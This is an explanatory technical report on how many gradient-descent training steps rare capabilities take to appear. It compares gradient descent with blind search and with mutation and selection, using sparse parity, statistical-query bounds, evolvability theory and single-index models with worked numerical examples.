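# How long rare but valuable capabilities take to appear under gradient-based training

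## What is being waited for, and what training has to go on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time so that the network does better on examples. Much of the improvement is gradual, but some skills can be absent for most of a training run and then appear over a small part of it. Others never appear, even where they would have been useful. This report is about how many training steps it takes for a skill to appear when it would lower the network's error or raise its reward.

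How long a rare skill takes to appear depends on what information training has to go on while the skill is still missing. Someone trying combinations on a padlock learns from a wrong one only that it was wrong. Gradient descent, the method used to train practically all modern networks, usually has more to go on, because the slope of the loss indicates which small changes to the network would reduce its error. Long waits tend to occur where that slope is close to zero.

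### Parameters, loss and slope

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey for policymakers, describes a network as layers of connected nodes, with a "weight" that sets the strength of each connection. A network's parameters are the numbers that training may change. Nearly all of them are weights, and people often use the two words interchangeably. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a family of language models for research on training, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

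The loss is a single number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. That loss is about 0.69 if the probability was a half and about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand.

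The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short distance downhill. One such update is a step, and the examples that go into it form a batch. In its plainest form the rule is

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch,

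where the learning rate is a small number that the experimenter chooses. With randomly drawn batches this is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. (Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* reserves that name for a batch of one example, but researchers apply it to larger batches too.)

Suppose a network has a single parameter w, which starts at 0, and its loss is (w − 3)². The slope at 0 is −6, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after twenty steps w is within 0.04 of the best value. If the loss is instead 9 everywhere except in a narrow dip between 2.9 and 3.1, the slope at 0 is zero, and w is still 0 after a million steps. The best value is as good and as close as before, but nothing at the starting point indicates that it exists.

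Real loss curves are seldom exactly flat, but a faint slope is nearly as bad. A slope of −0.006 instead of −6 makes the first step a thousand times shorter. A batch also gives only a noisy estimate of the slope. Suppose the true slope is 0.01 and the slopes from single examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 100 examples still scatters by 0.1, ten times the true slope. It takes about 10,000 examples to reduce the scatter to 0.01, the same size as the slope.

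Most current language models are transformers, in which attention heads move information between positions in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation. At each position, a head assigns attention weights to the positions it can read from. These weights sum to one, and the head uses them to take a weighted average of the information at those positions. A useful head may have to put nearly all its attention on one token out of thousands, and training has to find parameters that make it do so.

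Developers usually train such a model in stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and every token supplies a correct answer to learn from. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces its own outputs and a reward scores them. An automatic checker can score outputs such as mathematics solutions or code. A reward for a correct final answer carries much less information than a next-token loss, because a failed attempt simply scores zero, with no indication of what a better attempt would have looked like.

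### Dating the arrival of a skill

Here, a capability is something a trained model can do reliably, as measured by a stated test. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) counts a task as solved at a given training step if the network at that step answers fresh examples correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser criterion. A language model passes if, given a prompt with a known continuation, it assigns the correct token the highest probability. That probability can be only 10% if every other token has less, so the two criteria could place the appearance of the same skill at quite different times.

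The emergence time is the training step, or the number of examples, at which a capability first passes its threshold. Nobody tests a large model after every step, so the measured time has a margin of error. The Pythia models come with 154 saved checkpoints each: the starting weights, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. Baherwani and colleagues take the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passes and the one before it. Late in a run, this estimate can be off by up to 500 steps. Their search also assumes that the model keeps the skill once it has learned it, an assumption they checked.

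A run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can acquire a skill at different times, and one of them may end without it. The failed run's emergence time is known only to be later than the end of the run, so it can't be averaged with the others, and leaving it out makes the wait look shorter than it is. A median over all the seeds is safer, provided that more than half of them succeeded.

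Before the skill appears there is often a plateau, a stretch of training in which the measured loss or score hardly changes. As Barez and colleagues point out, a loss averaged over everything can hide an abrupt change in one skill. If a skill affects one token in 100,000 and cuts the loss on those tokens by 5, the overall loss falls by 0.00005, too little to see on a graph. A test of that skill alone would show a sudden drop in loss. The parameters can also keep changing while the score stays flat. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studies the changes that build up inside a model during such a stretch.

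Those internal changes often involve a circuit, a set of components inside a network that together carry out one computation. One much-studied circuit consists of two attention heads. The later one, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. A capability is defined by the network's behaviour rather than its mechanism, so it need not appear at the same time as the circuit behind it, and a half-built circuit may not improve any test score.

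### The arithmetic of blind search

The natural benchmark for any wait is the time that pure guessing would take. Blind random search draws candidate solutions independently and tests each one, making no use of earlier results. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first success comes on try number k is

(1 − p)^(k − 1) × p,

because k − 1 failures have to come first. This is the geometric distribution. The mean follows from a short argument in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020): a failed try wastes one turn and leaves the searcher exactly at the beginning. So the mean wait E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The median is shorter. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and for small p this reaches one half at about k = 0.69/p.

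If each try has a one in a thousand chance of success, the mean wait is 1,000 tries and the median is 693. About 37% of searches are still going after 1,000 tries, and about 5% after 3,000. A searcher who has already failed 1,000 times still has another 1,000 tries to go on average, because past failures don't change the chance that the next try succeeds.

The first success is more likely to come on the first try than on any other single try, because each further try multiplies the probability by 1 − p, which is less than one. If a training method amounted to blind search, a few out of a great many runs would therefore succeed almost at once. Barak and colleagues use this prediction to test whether SGD behaves that way. Descent down a steady slope, as in the run with loss (w − 3)², takes about the same number of steps every time and never succeeds on the first.

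Blind search quickly becomes impractical as the target grows more specific. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) notes that each random try has a 2^(−n) chance of hitting one particular string of n bits. The mean wait is about a million tries for 20 bits and about 10^15 for 50 bits, which would take some 36 years at a million tries a second. Keeping a list of failed strings to avoid repeats would only halve the mean wait.

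### Rare in the data, among weight settings, or in the model's outputs

When someone calls a capability rare, they may have any of three different things in mind, and each produces its own kind of wait.

A skill can be rare in the data, in which case the wait is for exposure. Suppose an obscure notation turns up once in every billion tokens. A Pythia model processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so it encounters the notation once in 477 steps on average, and about 300 times over its whole run. The batches in between contain nothing directly about it. If a model needs a fixed number of encounters to learn the skill, halving the frequency doubles the wait, though practice on related material may help.

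A skill can also be rare among weight settings. In sparse parity, the task is to tell whether a hidden set of input bits holds an odd or even number of ones, and every training example exercises this skill. Yet Barak and colleagues note that the probability of random starting weights landing near a solution shrinks exponentially with the length of the input, so the expected wait for someone drawing weights at random grows exponentially.

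This sort of rarity is easy to overrate, because gradient descent does not draw weights at random. Suppose that, for the earlier loss (w − 3)², w must come within a millionth of 3. Only one in a billion of the values between −1,000 and 1,000 qualifies, but gradient descent from 0 gets there in 67 steps. The long waits come when the target is tiny and the loss around it is flat instead of sloping towards it.

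Finally, a skill can be rare in the model's own outputs, and this is the kind of rarity that matters in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of 10,000 and earns a reward only for a correct answer. The probability that a model gives to successful outputs before reinforcement learning is called coverage, and here it is 0.0001. By the geometric formula, the first reward takes 10,000 attempts on average. At 64 attempts per step, this problem contributes nothing for about 157 steps, unless training on other problems raises the odds in the meantime.

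The remedy depends on which of these is causing the delay. Putting more of the obscure notation into the training text would shorten the first wait. For parity, the relevant share of the data can't be raised because it is already 100%. In the reinforcement-learning case, training the model to imitate a single worked solution might be enough, if anyone has one.

### Steps, examples, tokens and computation

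A wait of "10,000 steps" means little without the batch size. In Pythia, each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so the full run of 143,000 steps covers just under 300 billion. Under online training, where each example is used only once, the number of distinct examples is steps times batch size, but it is smaller if data repeats. Pythia includes both cases. The standard models made less than one pass through a collection of about 334 billion tokens, while a second set of models made roughly one and a half passes through a version without near-duplicates, which had about 207 billion tokens.

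Which of two training runs is faster can depend on whether time is measured in steps or tokens. A bigger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient, so a network needs fewer steps to reach a given loss. Beyond the critical batch size, this benefit shrinks because the extra examples mostly repeat information already in the batch. *Power Lines* (2025) defines this size as the minimum number of tokens needed to reach the target loss divided by the minimum number of steps needed to reach it. Training at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps.

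Suppose the minimums are 10 billion tokens and 10,000 steps, which makes the critical batch one million tokens. On the trade-off curve that goes with this definition, a run with batches of 250,000 tokens needs 50,000 steps and 12.5 billion tokens. A run with batches of 4 million tokens needs 12,500 steps and 50 billion tokens, which is a quarter of the steps but four times the data. Small batches are better for anyone short of data, but a laboratory with idle processors and a deadline might well prefer large ones, since many processors can work on the examples in a batch at once.

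When networks differ in size, which one learned faster can depend on whether you count computation or steps and tokens, because the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest Pythia model has about 600 times as many parameters as the smallest, excluding those that convert tokens into numbers and back. If it acquired a skill in a tenth of the steps and tokens, it would still have used about 60 times the computation.

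Comparisons between guessing and gradient descent should account for computation, because a try takes less of it than a gradient step. If each try takes a fixed time T and succeeds with probability p, the mean time to success is T/p. Testing a candidate means running the network forwards on some examples. A gradient step on the same examples also traces the error back through every layer, so it takes about three times as much computation. Guessing the 50-bit string takes about 10^15 tries on average, which is as much computation as about a third that many gradient steps.

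## Blind guessing, mutation with selection, and gradient descent compared

Guessing a 50-bit string takes so long because a failed guess doesn't show which bits were right. Mutation with selection falls between blind guessing and gradient descent. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. Natural evolution works this way, and it has produced eyes and brains without computing gradients. Nobody would expect that from drawing whole genomes at random every generation.

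An experimenter could run all three methods on the same network with d weights. Blind guessing draws new random values for all d weights on every try, and each try yields a single number, the loss.

Mutation with selection keeps one set of weights, the parent. Each step adds a small random change to every weight and tests the resulting mutant. The better of the parent and the mutant becomes the next parent, so improvements accumulate. But each test still returns only one number, and a rejected mutant rules out only one of a great many directions.

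Gradient descent also keeps one set of weights, but each step finds the slopes for all d weights using about as much computation as three tests. A searcher who could only run tests would have to nudge each weight in turn to get the same slopes, which would take a million and one tests for a network with a million weights.

### How much of the slope a random mutation catches

Suppose a mutation moves the weights in a uniformly random direction. Its alignment with the downhill direction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if the mutation goes straight uphill. If we rotate the axes so that downhill lies along the first one, the alignment is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. With d weights, the squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each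 square averages 1/d. The typical size of the alignment is therefore about 1/√d, or a thousandth for a million weights, and half of all mutations point uphill.

How much this costs depends on how sharply the loss curves. Let G be the length of the gradient, and suppose that the slope along any line changes at a rate of at most C per unit of distance. A move of length s with alignment a then lowers the loss by at least

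s × a × G − C × s²/2.

The best choice of s is aG/C, which guarantees a gain of a²G²/(2C). The alignment a is squared because a badly aimed step gains less per unit of distance and also has to be shorter. Gradient descent has an alignment of 1, while a random line has a squared alignment of 1/d on average. A search along random lines therefore has a guaranteed gain per step that is d times smaller on average, and it needs about d times as many steps to make the same progress. The standard bounds for gradient-free optimisation of smooth functions contain this extra factor of d.

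The bound holds only if the loss is smooth and the searcher can find which way along the line is downhill and how far to go, which takes extra tests with very little noise. The factor of d also assumes that every direction matters. If the loss depends on only r of the d directions, and about equally on each, the rest of the mutation does no harm, and a searcher who takes the best step along each random line loses a factor of r instead of d. A network with a billion weights may therefore be much easier to improve by mutation than its size suggests, which is one reason guessing near trained weights has a better chance than guessing from scratch.

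Testing many mutants and keeping only the best is an inefficient way to make up the difference. With a million weights and 1,000 mutants, the best one has an alignment of about 3.2 thousandths. Its squared alignment is roughly ten times that of a single mutant, but finding it takes a thousand times as many tests. Selection is inefficient because it discards most of the information from the losing mutants. Measuring the slope along all 1,000 random lines and combining the results into one step would give the full thousandfold improvement.

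One advantage of mutation is that it can jump. Gradient descent could never find the dip between 2.9 and 3.1 in the earlier flat loss, but drawing mutants uniformly between −5 and 5 finds it after 50 tries on average. This is blind search again, though, and it scales just as badly. With a hundred weights and an equally narrow dip in each, the chance of success per try is about 10^(−170).

### Three bits out of fifty

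Sparse parity is a good task for comparing the three methods because the right answer is simple, but answers close to it do no better than random guesses. Following the notation of Barak and colleagues, each bit is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the k relevant bits. With n = 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. If k is unknown, there are 2^50 possible subsets, about 10^15.

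In principle, very little data is needed to determine the correct triple, but finding the triple that fits the data is difficult. Each random example eliminates a wrong triple with probability one half, so about 15 examples should nearly suffice, since 2^15 is 32,768. On average, 0.6 wrong triples remain after 15 examples and 0.02 after 20.

Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, and the guess is 1, 2 and 4. When the predicted label is multiplied by the true label, bits 1 and 2 each appear twice and cancel, which leaves bit 3 times bit 4. The prediction is correct when this product is +1, which happens exactly half the time. All 19,599 wrong triples are correct on 50% of examples, so a guess with two of the three bits right scores the same as a guess with none right.

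If the label were instead +1 only when all three relevant bits are +1, a guessed triple with no bits right would agree with the label on 78.1% of examples, one with one bit right on 81.3%, with two on 87.5% and with all three on 100%. A searcher could then swap one bit at a time and keep the swaps that helped. Each triple has 141 neighbours that differ from it in one bit, so three rounds, or 423 tests, would be enough. The two problems have the same number of candidates and equally few correct ones, and differ only in partial credit. Parity gives none, so mutation with selection applied to triples moves at random among equally useless guesses until it happens to find the right one.

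### What can be learned from averages

Gradient descent isn't restricted to guessing triples, so it might use a better method, but a theorem limits how much better that method can be. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys the model behind the theorem. In this model, the learner never sees an individual example. It chooses a function of the inputs and label and receives the function's average, which may be wrong by up to a stated tolerance τ. Each slope in a gradient is such an average, and estimating it from a finite batch makes it imprecise.

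For parity, the useful questions are about how strongly some function h of the inputs, with values between −1 and 1, correlates with the label. The 19,600 triple parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of h's correlations with them add up to at most 1. For a tolerance τ, h can therefore have a correlation of τ or more with at most 1/τ² of them. Zero is an acceptable answer for every other candidate, so if the answers are all zero, each question eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is at most 100 candidates per question, and the learner needs about 196 questions.

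In general, the number of questions multiplied by 1/τ² must be at least of order n^k. A learner can use fewer questions if the answers are more precise, but computing an answer with tolerance τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples. Barak and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a single gradient step on a batch of order n^k examples can reveal the relevant bits. Each gradient provides the answer to one question per weight, so the bound applies to total computation and not just to the number of steps.

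The bound does not apply to learners that look at examples one by one. Learning parity without noise amounts to solving a system of linear equations. Gaussian elimination, the standard method, does this with about n examples and about n³ operations, even if k is unknown. For n = 50 that is about 125,000 operations. Elimination fails once a few labels are wrong, whereas gradient descent tolerates noise fairly well. In one of Barak and colleagues' experiments, a network with 100 hidden neurons still learned the 50-bit, three-part parity when 49% of the training labels had been flipped, so it was not using elimination.

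### Neural networks trained on parity

Barak and colleagues trained many different networks on small parity problems. In the main grid of experiments, n was 10, 20 or 30 and k was 2, 3 or 4. The grid covered fifteen network configurations, including ordinary two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons and single neurons with unusual response curves. It also varied the loss function, the distribution of starting weights and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024.

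Every combination passed a lenient test, which required at least 5 of 25 runs to reach 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps, using the best of four learning rates. Transformers were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16 and Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

On these small problems, the number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. The time needed for blind search over weights would grow exponentially with n regardless of k, so this result is evidence that training was not a blind search. An ordinary two-layer network has no built-in preference for functions of few bits, yet it learned faster when fewer bits mattered.

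The distribution of waiting times is better evidence against random guessing. If each run had drawn one random triple per step, with n = 50 and k = 3, about 51 runs in a million would have succeeded on the first step. Barak and colleagues plotted histograms over a million runs, and no run finished in much less than the median time, although some took far longer.

Several runs that started from identical weights but saw different streams of examples finished at similar times. Changing the starting weights made much more difference, so most of the random variation in waiting time was determined before a run saw any data. If training were a random search, "bouncing around" until it found the answer, the examples seen along the way should have mattered much more.

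As n increased further, the waits under gradient descent began to grow faster than the power law from the small problems predicted. Exhaustive search over sets of k bits does not have this extra slowdown. The suggested explanation is that the weights drift during training, so later gradients no longer measure the signal present at the start. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate from the small experiments to n = 1,000.

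### The signal under the plateau

Gradient descent can find the relevant bits even though no partly correct triple is any better than chance. To explain how, Barak and colleagues start with a single neuron that adds up all n bits and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Every weight starts at 1. The loss is minus the product of the output and the label.

The slope for a given weight depends on the average of label × bit over the examples where the sum is positive. If the bit is relevant, it cancels out of the label and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. The sign of the sum is a majority vote among the bits, which correlates more strongly with products of few bits than with products of many. The relevant weights therefore have steeper slopes. The difference is called the Fourier gap, because these correlations are the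 Fourier coefficients of the majority function.

For n = 49 and k = 4, the slopes are about 0.0012 in size for the four relevant weights and 0.00008 for the other 45. The slope from a single example is −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so it takes about 340,000 examples for the noise in the average to fall to the size of the relevant slopes. The gradient identifies the four relevant bits, but finding them this way takes about as much work as checking all 211,876 possible sets of four bits. For general k, the gap between the two sizes of slope shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), and the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1).

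With k = 3, this neuron has no signal because symmetry makes every slope exactly zero. A bias, which is a constant added to the sum, breaks the symmetry. Barak and colleagues found that some of their configurations failed for odd k without one. Whether the slopes are nonzero therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

Training with small batches gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient at each step. Each step moves the relevant weights slightly in a consistent direction, while the noise moves all the weights at random. The consistent movement grows in proportion to the number of steps and the random movement only as its square root, so the relevant weights eventually stand out. Barak and colleagues tracked individual weights and saw the relevant ones grow throughout the plateau. The loss began to fall visibly only once the relevant weights had overtaken all the others.

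A second model shows why the end comes so abruptly. Its inputs form k blocks with one relevant bit in each, and the network multiplies k weighted sums, one per block. With exact gradients and the same loss as before, only the relevant weights change, and the slope for each is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If k is 3 and all the weights start at 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², so w = 1/(1 − t) in suitable units of time.

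At t = 0.9, w is only 10. If each block has 400 bits, the other 399 still outweigh it, and the network is right about 52.8% of the time. Its accuracy rises to nearly 100% in the last tenth of the training time. This training process has no randomness, so a long plateau followed by sudden success isn't evidence that the success depended on a lucky step.

Training on this task can also proceed without a plateau. Barak and colleagues saw the error fall steadily from the start when they used large batches and 1,000 hidden neurons that raise their input to the power k. They could not explain why this happened with some response curves and not others.

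Depth can also provide a gradient. A layer of neurons that square their input can represent the parity of two bits but not four, and if the first layer is trained alone on a four-bit parity, its gradient is zero. But when all the layers were trained together, three-layer networks of this kind learned four-bit parities on inputs of up to 30 bits, in all ten runs and within 20,000 steps. The later layers determine how a change in the first layer affects the loss, so the first layer's gradient becomes nonzero when all the layers change together.

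### How much better than exhaustive search?

Gradient descent does far better on sparse parity than drawing weights at random. But if k = 3 is known, one can search all 19,600 triples, and gradient descent doesn't improve on the order of that search. A wrong triple fails after two examples on average, so the full search takes about 39,000 checks. A network trained with batches of 32 processes that many examples in 1,225 steps, using much more computation per example.

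Knowing k in advance also helps less than it might seem. A searcher who didn't know k could try the single bits first, then the pairs, then the triples, for a total of 20,875 candidates. The comparison with 2^50 subsets makes gradient descent look better than it should, because a sensible searcher would never try them in arbitrary order.

Gradient descent has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know in advance that the answer is a parity. Exhaustive search needs a list of candidates that contains the solution, and no such list exists for most skills worth having. Parity is also close to a worst case, since in most tasks an incomplete solution improves the score. Theorists place tasks between the two extremes using the information exponent, which measures how flat the loss is at the start of training, and the leap, which measures how many variables must be found together.

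### Evolution as a learning algorithm

The factor of d suggests that mutation with selection is impractically slow for large networks. This is compatible with a well-known theorem that evolution and a large class of learning algorithms are equally powerful.

The theorem concerns Leslie Valiant's model of evolution, which *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan, 2010) describes in detail. An organism is a rule that maps circumstances to one of two responses, and an ideal rule gives the best response in every circumstance. An organism's performance is its correlation with the ideal rule, from −1 to 1. In each generation, the process tests all the current rule's possible mutants on a sample of circumstances. If any beat the current rule by more than a certain margin, one of them becomes the next rule, with more common mutations more likely to be chosen. Otherwise, the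 next rule is a roughly neutral mutant, which may be the current rule itself.

A class of ideal rules is evolvable if some such scheme gets close to any rule in the class within polynomial limits. The number of mutants, the sample size and the number of generations must grow no faster than a fixed power of n and of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in performance.

Evolution in this model can do no more than a learner that asks about correlations, because it measures only correlations with the ideal rule. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, reports his earlier proof that the two are equivalent when performance is a correlation between two-valued rules. If organisms may have graded responses and performance is measured by squared error, evolution becomes as powerful as learning with statistical queries of any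 kind. When the distribution of circumstances is known, correlational queries are also as powerful as statistical queries of any kind, since Reyzin shows that two correlational queries, plus two that don't involve the label, can replace any statistical query.

In the same paper, Feldman gives a construction that he notes closely resembles a form of gradient descent. Suppose the current rule isn't close to the ideal one, and the pool of possible mutations contains a function g whose correlation with the remaining error is at least γ. Adding γ × g to the rule then reduces the squared error by at least γ². Starting from a squared error of 1, this can happen at most 1/γ² times, so a γ of 0.01 means at most 10,000 generations. Feldman shows that a suitable pool of polynomial size exists whenever statistical queries can learn the class over the given distribution.

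However, this limit depends on the pool of mutations. The theorem shows that someone could design suitable mutations for a given class of rules, but it doesn't show that random changes to a neural network's weights would work. With a poor pool, γ might be a millionth, which would raise the limit to a trillion generations.

"Polynomial" is also a very generous standard for speed. For parities of three bits, a mutation scheme could include every triple in each generation's pool. With n = 50, that means 19,600 mutants, one of which is certain to be right, so evolution succeeds in a single generation. The definition allows this exhaustive search because the number of triples grows only as n³. The theorem does rule out evolving arbitrary parities, where any number of bits may be relevant, because there are 2^n of them.

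A slowdown by a factor of d is polynomial too, so the equivalence doesn't rule it out. The two methods would still be equivalent under the theorem if gradient descent took a day and mutation with selection took a billion days. Kanade and colleagues make the related point that the general conversion from query algorithms shows that an evolution scheme exists, but purpose-built schemes can scale with much lower powers of n. For n = 1,000, n² is a million generations and n⁴ is a trillion.

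### Does gradient descent just sample at random?

Another line of research seems to put gradient descent much closer to blind search than this suggests. A large network can fit a small training set in many ways, most of which might be useless on new examples, yet training usually finds one that generalises. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues argued that gradient descent behaves roughly as if it picked at random among the weights that fit, so the network's design mostly explains why the result generalises. The usual explanation is that gradient descent itself is biased towards good solutions.

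Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested a "guess and check" method that draws weights uniformly at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. With small training sets, the networks it found were about as accurate on new examples as those trained with SGD. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the network's architecture, because most random weights in a standard network produce simple functions. The result held with a different loss function but disappeared with an architecture built without that bias toward simple functions.

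Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They trained 2,000 small image classifiers by each method on 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new pictures and guess and check 82.8%. But weights that large produce very confident outputs, so once a network classifies all 16 pictures correctly, its loss is tiny, the slopes are close to zero and SGD in effect stops. With conventional, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not change, because rescaling a layer of such a network doesn't change its classifications.

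They also disputed Mingard and colleagues' argument because it relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks. In their experiments, extra width improved the solutions found by SGD but hardly affected those found by guessing. Extra depth made both worse, which they attributed to the architecture.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that how well guess and check works can depend on a network's width and depth. It studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a network has to reconstruct a matrix from incomplete measurements. As the network gets wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. But guess and check approaches perfection as the network gets deeper, if the weights are suitably normalised and the layers are linear.

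*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a more favourable result for random sampling. If a small network can explain the data, an enormous number of weight settings in a large network will reproduce that small network. Given enough examples, these outnumber the settings that fit the data by accident, so a random choice among all the settings that fit will probably generalise.

The architecture clearly accounts for much of how well a network performs, and Peleg and Hein's 96.3% is fairly strong evidence that gradient descent also contributes. But these comparisons don't measure how long training takes. They all compare the quality of the weights after both methods have found ones that fit. Two searches can produce equally good networks even if one takes a trillion times longer.

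Peleg and Hein's baseline for guessing is a rule that labels pictures at random, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting 16 of them right. Their SGD runs took 480 steps, at two pictures a step. For 32 pictures, the same training schedule would take 960 steps, while the baseline would rise to about 4.3 billion tries. Real networks may do better than the baseline on real pictures, but the number of tries still grows exponentially, which is why they used only very small training sets with two classes. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their random learner "cannot be feasibly implemented".

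## Flat starting points and skills made of several parts

Sparse parity gives gradient descent very little signal at the start, because a nearly correct answer scores no better than a guess. Most tasks are easier. For some simple families of tasks, mathematicians can calculate how flat the loss is around a random starting point and use that to work out how many examples training will need.

### One hidden direction

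The simplest such family is the single-index model. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and its label depends on just one weighted sum of them:

label = f(v · x), where v · x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_d x_d.

The function f is known, but the list of weights v is hidden. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so v is a direction in d dimensions. The learner must turn its own direction w towards v. *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) works out how many examples online SGD needs to do this.

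The overlap m = w · v measures progress. It is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d, for the same reason that a random mutation has an alignment of about 1/√d with the downhill direction. For d = 1,000, that overlap is about 0.03, and the probability that a random direction overlaps v by 0.5 or more is below 10^(−60), so blind search has almost no chance of getting that far.

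### The information exponent

The inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so the average loss depends on w only through m. Near m = 0 it has the form

loss = constant − c × m^k + smaller terms,

where c is positive and k is the lowest power of m that appears. This k is the information exponent. Formally, the first k − 1 derivatives of the loss at m = 0 are zero and the kth is negative. The slope near the start is proportional to m^(k−1). With m = 0.03, a target with k = 2 offers about 3% of the slope that it would offer at full overlap, and a target with k = 3 offers about 0.1%.

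For squared error, k depends only on f. If z is a standard normal number and f(z) is correlated with z, then k = 1. This holds for z³, because the average of z × z³ is 3. Subtracting 3z from the function lowers that average to 3 − 3 = 0, which removes the slope that would have guided the learner at the start and raises k to 3.

| k | Example of f(z) | Examples needed, in order of size | For d = 1,000 |
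|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z or z³ | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | d log d | 6,900 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1 billion |

In general, the count is of order d^(k−1) for k of 3 or more. These figures leave out constant factors. The proof that SGD succeeds also needs extra logarithmic factors, which multiply the count by about 48 for k = 3 and d = 1,000. The total is then a few tens of millions of examples, which is still far more manageable than 10^60 guesses.

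### Why a flat start costs so many examples

The d² figure for k = 3 comes from a trade-off between speed and noise. With a learning rate of δ/d, and leaving out constants, each example raises the overlap m by (δ/d) × m² on average. Because its growth rate is proportional to m², the overlap spends most of its time small, as the relevant weights did in the block model of parity. Starting from 1/√d, it takes about √d × d/δ examples to become large. For d = 1,000 and δ = 1, that would be only 32,000 examples.

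But each example also pushes m up or down at random by about δ/d. After T examples, this noise adds up to about δ√T/d, which exceeds the starting overlap of 1/√d once T passes d/δ². With δ = 1, that happens after 1,000 examples, well before the 32,000 needed for the climb. A smaller δ slows the climb but delays the noise by more. The climb finishes before the noise takes over only if δ is about 1/√d or smaller, and at that value both take about d² examples. For d = 1,000, δ has to be about 32 times smaller, and the wait grows to a million examples.

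*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) studies what happens if δ stays fixed as d grows. Over a number of examples proportional to d, the overlap fluctuates at about its starting size. If k is 3 or more and the weights start at a length that training keeps stable, training on average pulls the overlap back towards zero. For k = 2, the average pull can go either way. For f(z) = z², its direction depends on the learning rate and the label noise.

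Ben Arous and colleagues divide training into a search phase, in which the overlap is still negligible, and a descent phase, in which it rises to nearly 1. When k is at least 2, the share of examples used in the descent phase approaches zero as d grows. They illustrated this with simulations of z³ − 3z in 3,000 dimensions. Runs from random starts took almost all of their 90 million examples to reach a noticeable overlap, while runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 converged within 1.5 million.

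The four runs from random starts also left the search phase at visibly different times, whereas the others all stayed close to the predicted curve. One reason is the starting overlap. In the noise-free equation for k = 3, a run that begins with half the usual overlap takes twice as long to leave the search phase. The theorem also assumes that the overlap starts positive, which is true of half of all random starts.

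### From simplified SGD to ordinary SGD

These proofs cover a simplified version of SGD that rescales w to length 1 after every step and uses a small learning rate. The statistical-query lower bounds have a different weakness: they allow worst-case errors in the query answers, whereas real gradient noise comes from randomly sampled examples.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves a lower bound for ordinary SGD with one fresh example per step. Each step adds a multiple of the current input to a neuron's weights. If those multiples were fixed in advance, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and their overlap with v would stay near 1/√d. The multiples actually depend on the inputs and on everything that came before, but the proof shows that the weights still behave roughly like such a random walk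 as long as the true slope is small and the updates aren't dominated by rare, huge gradients.

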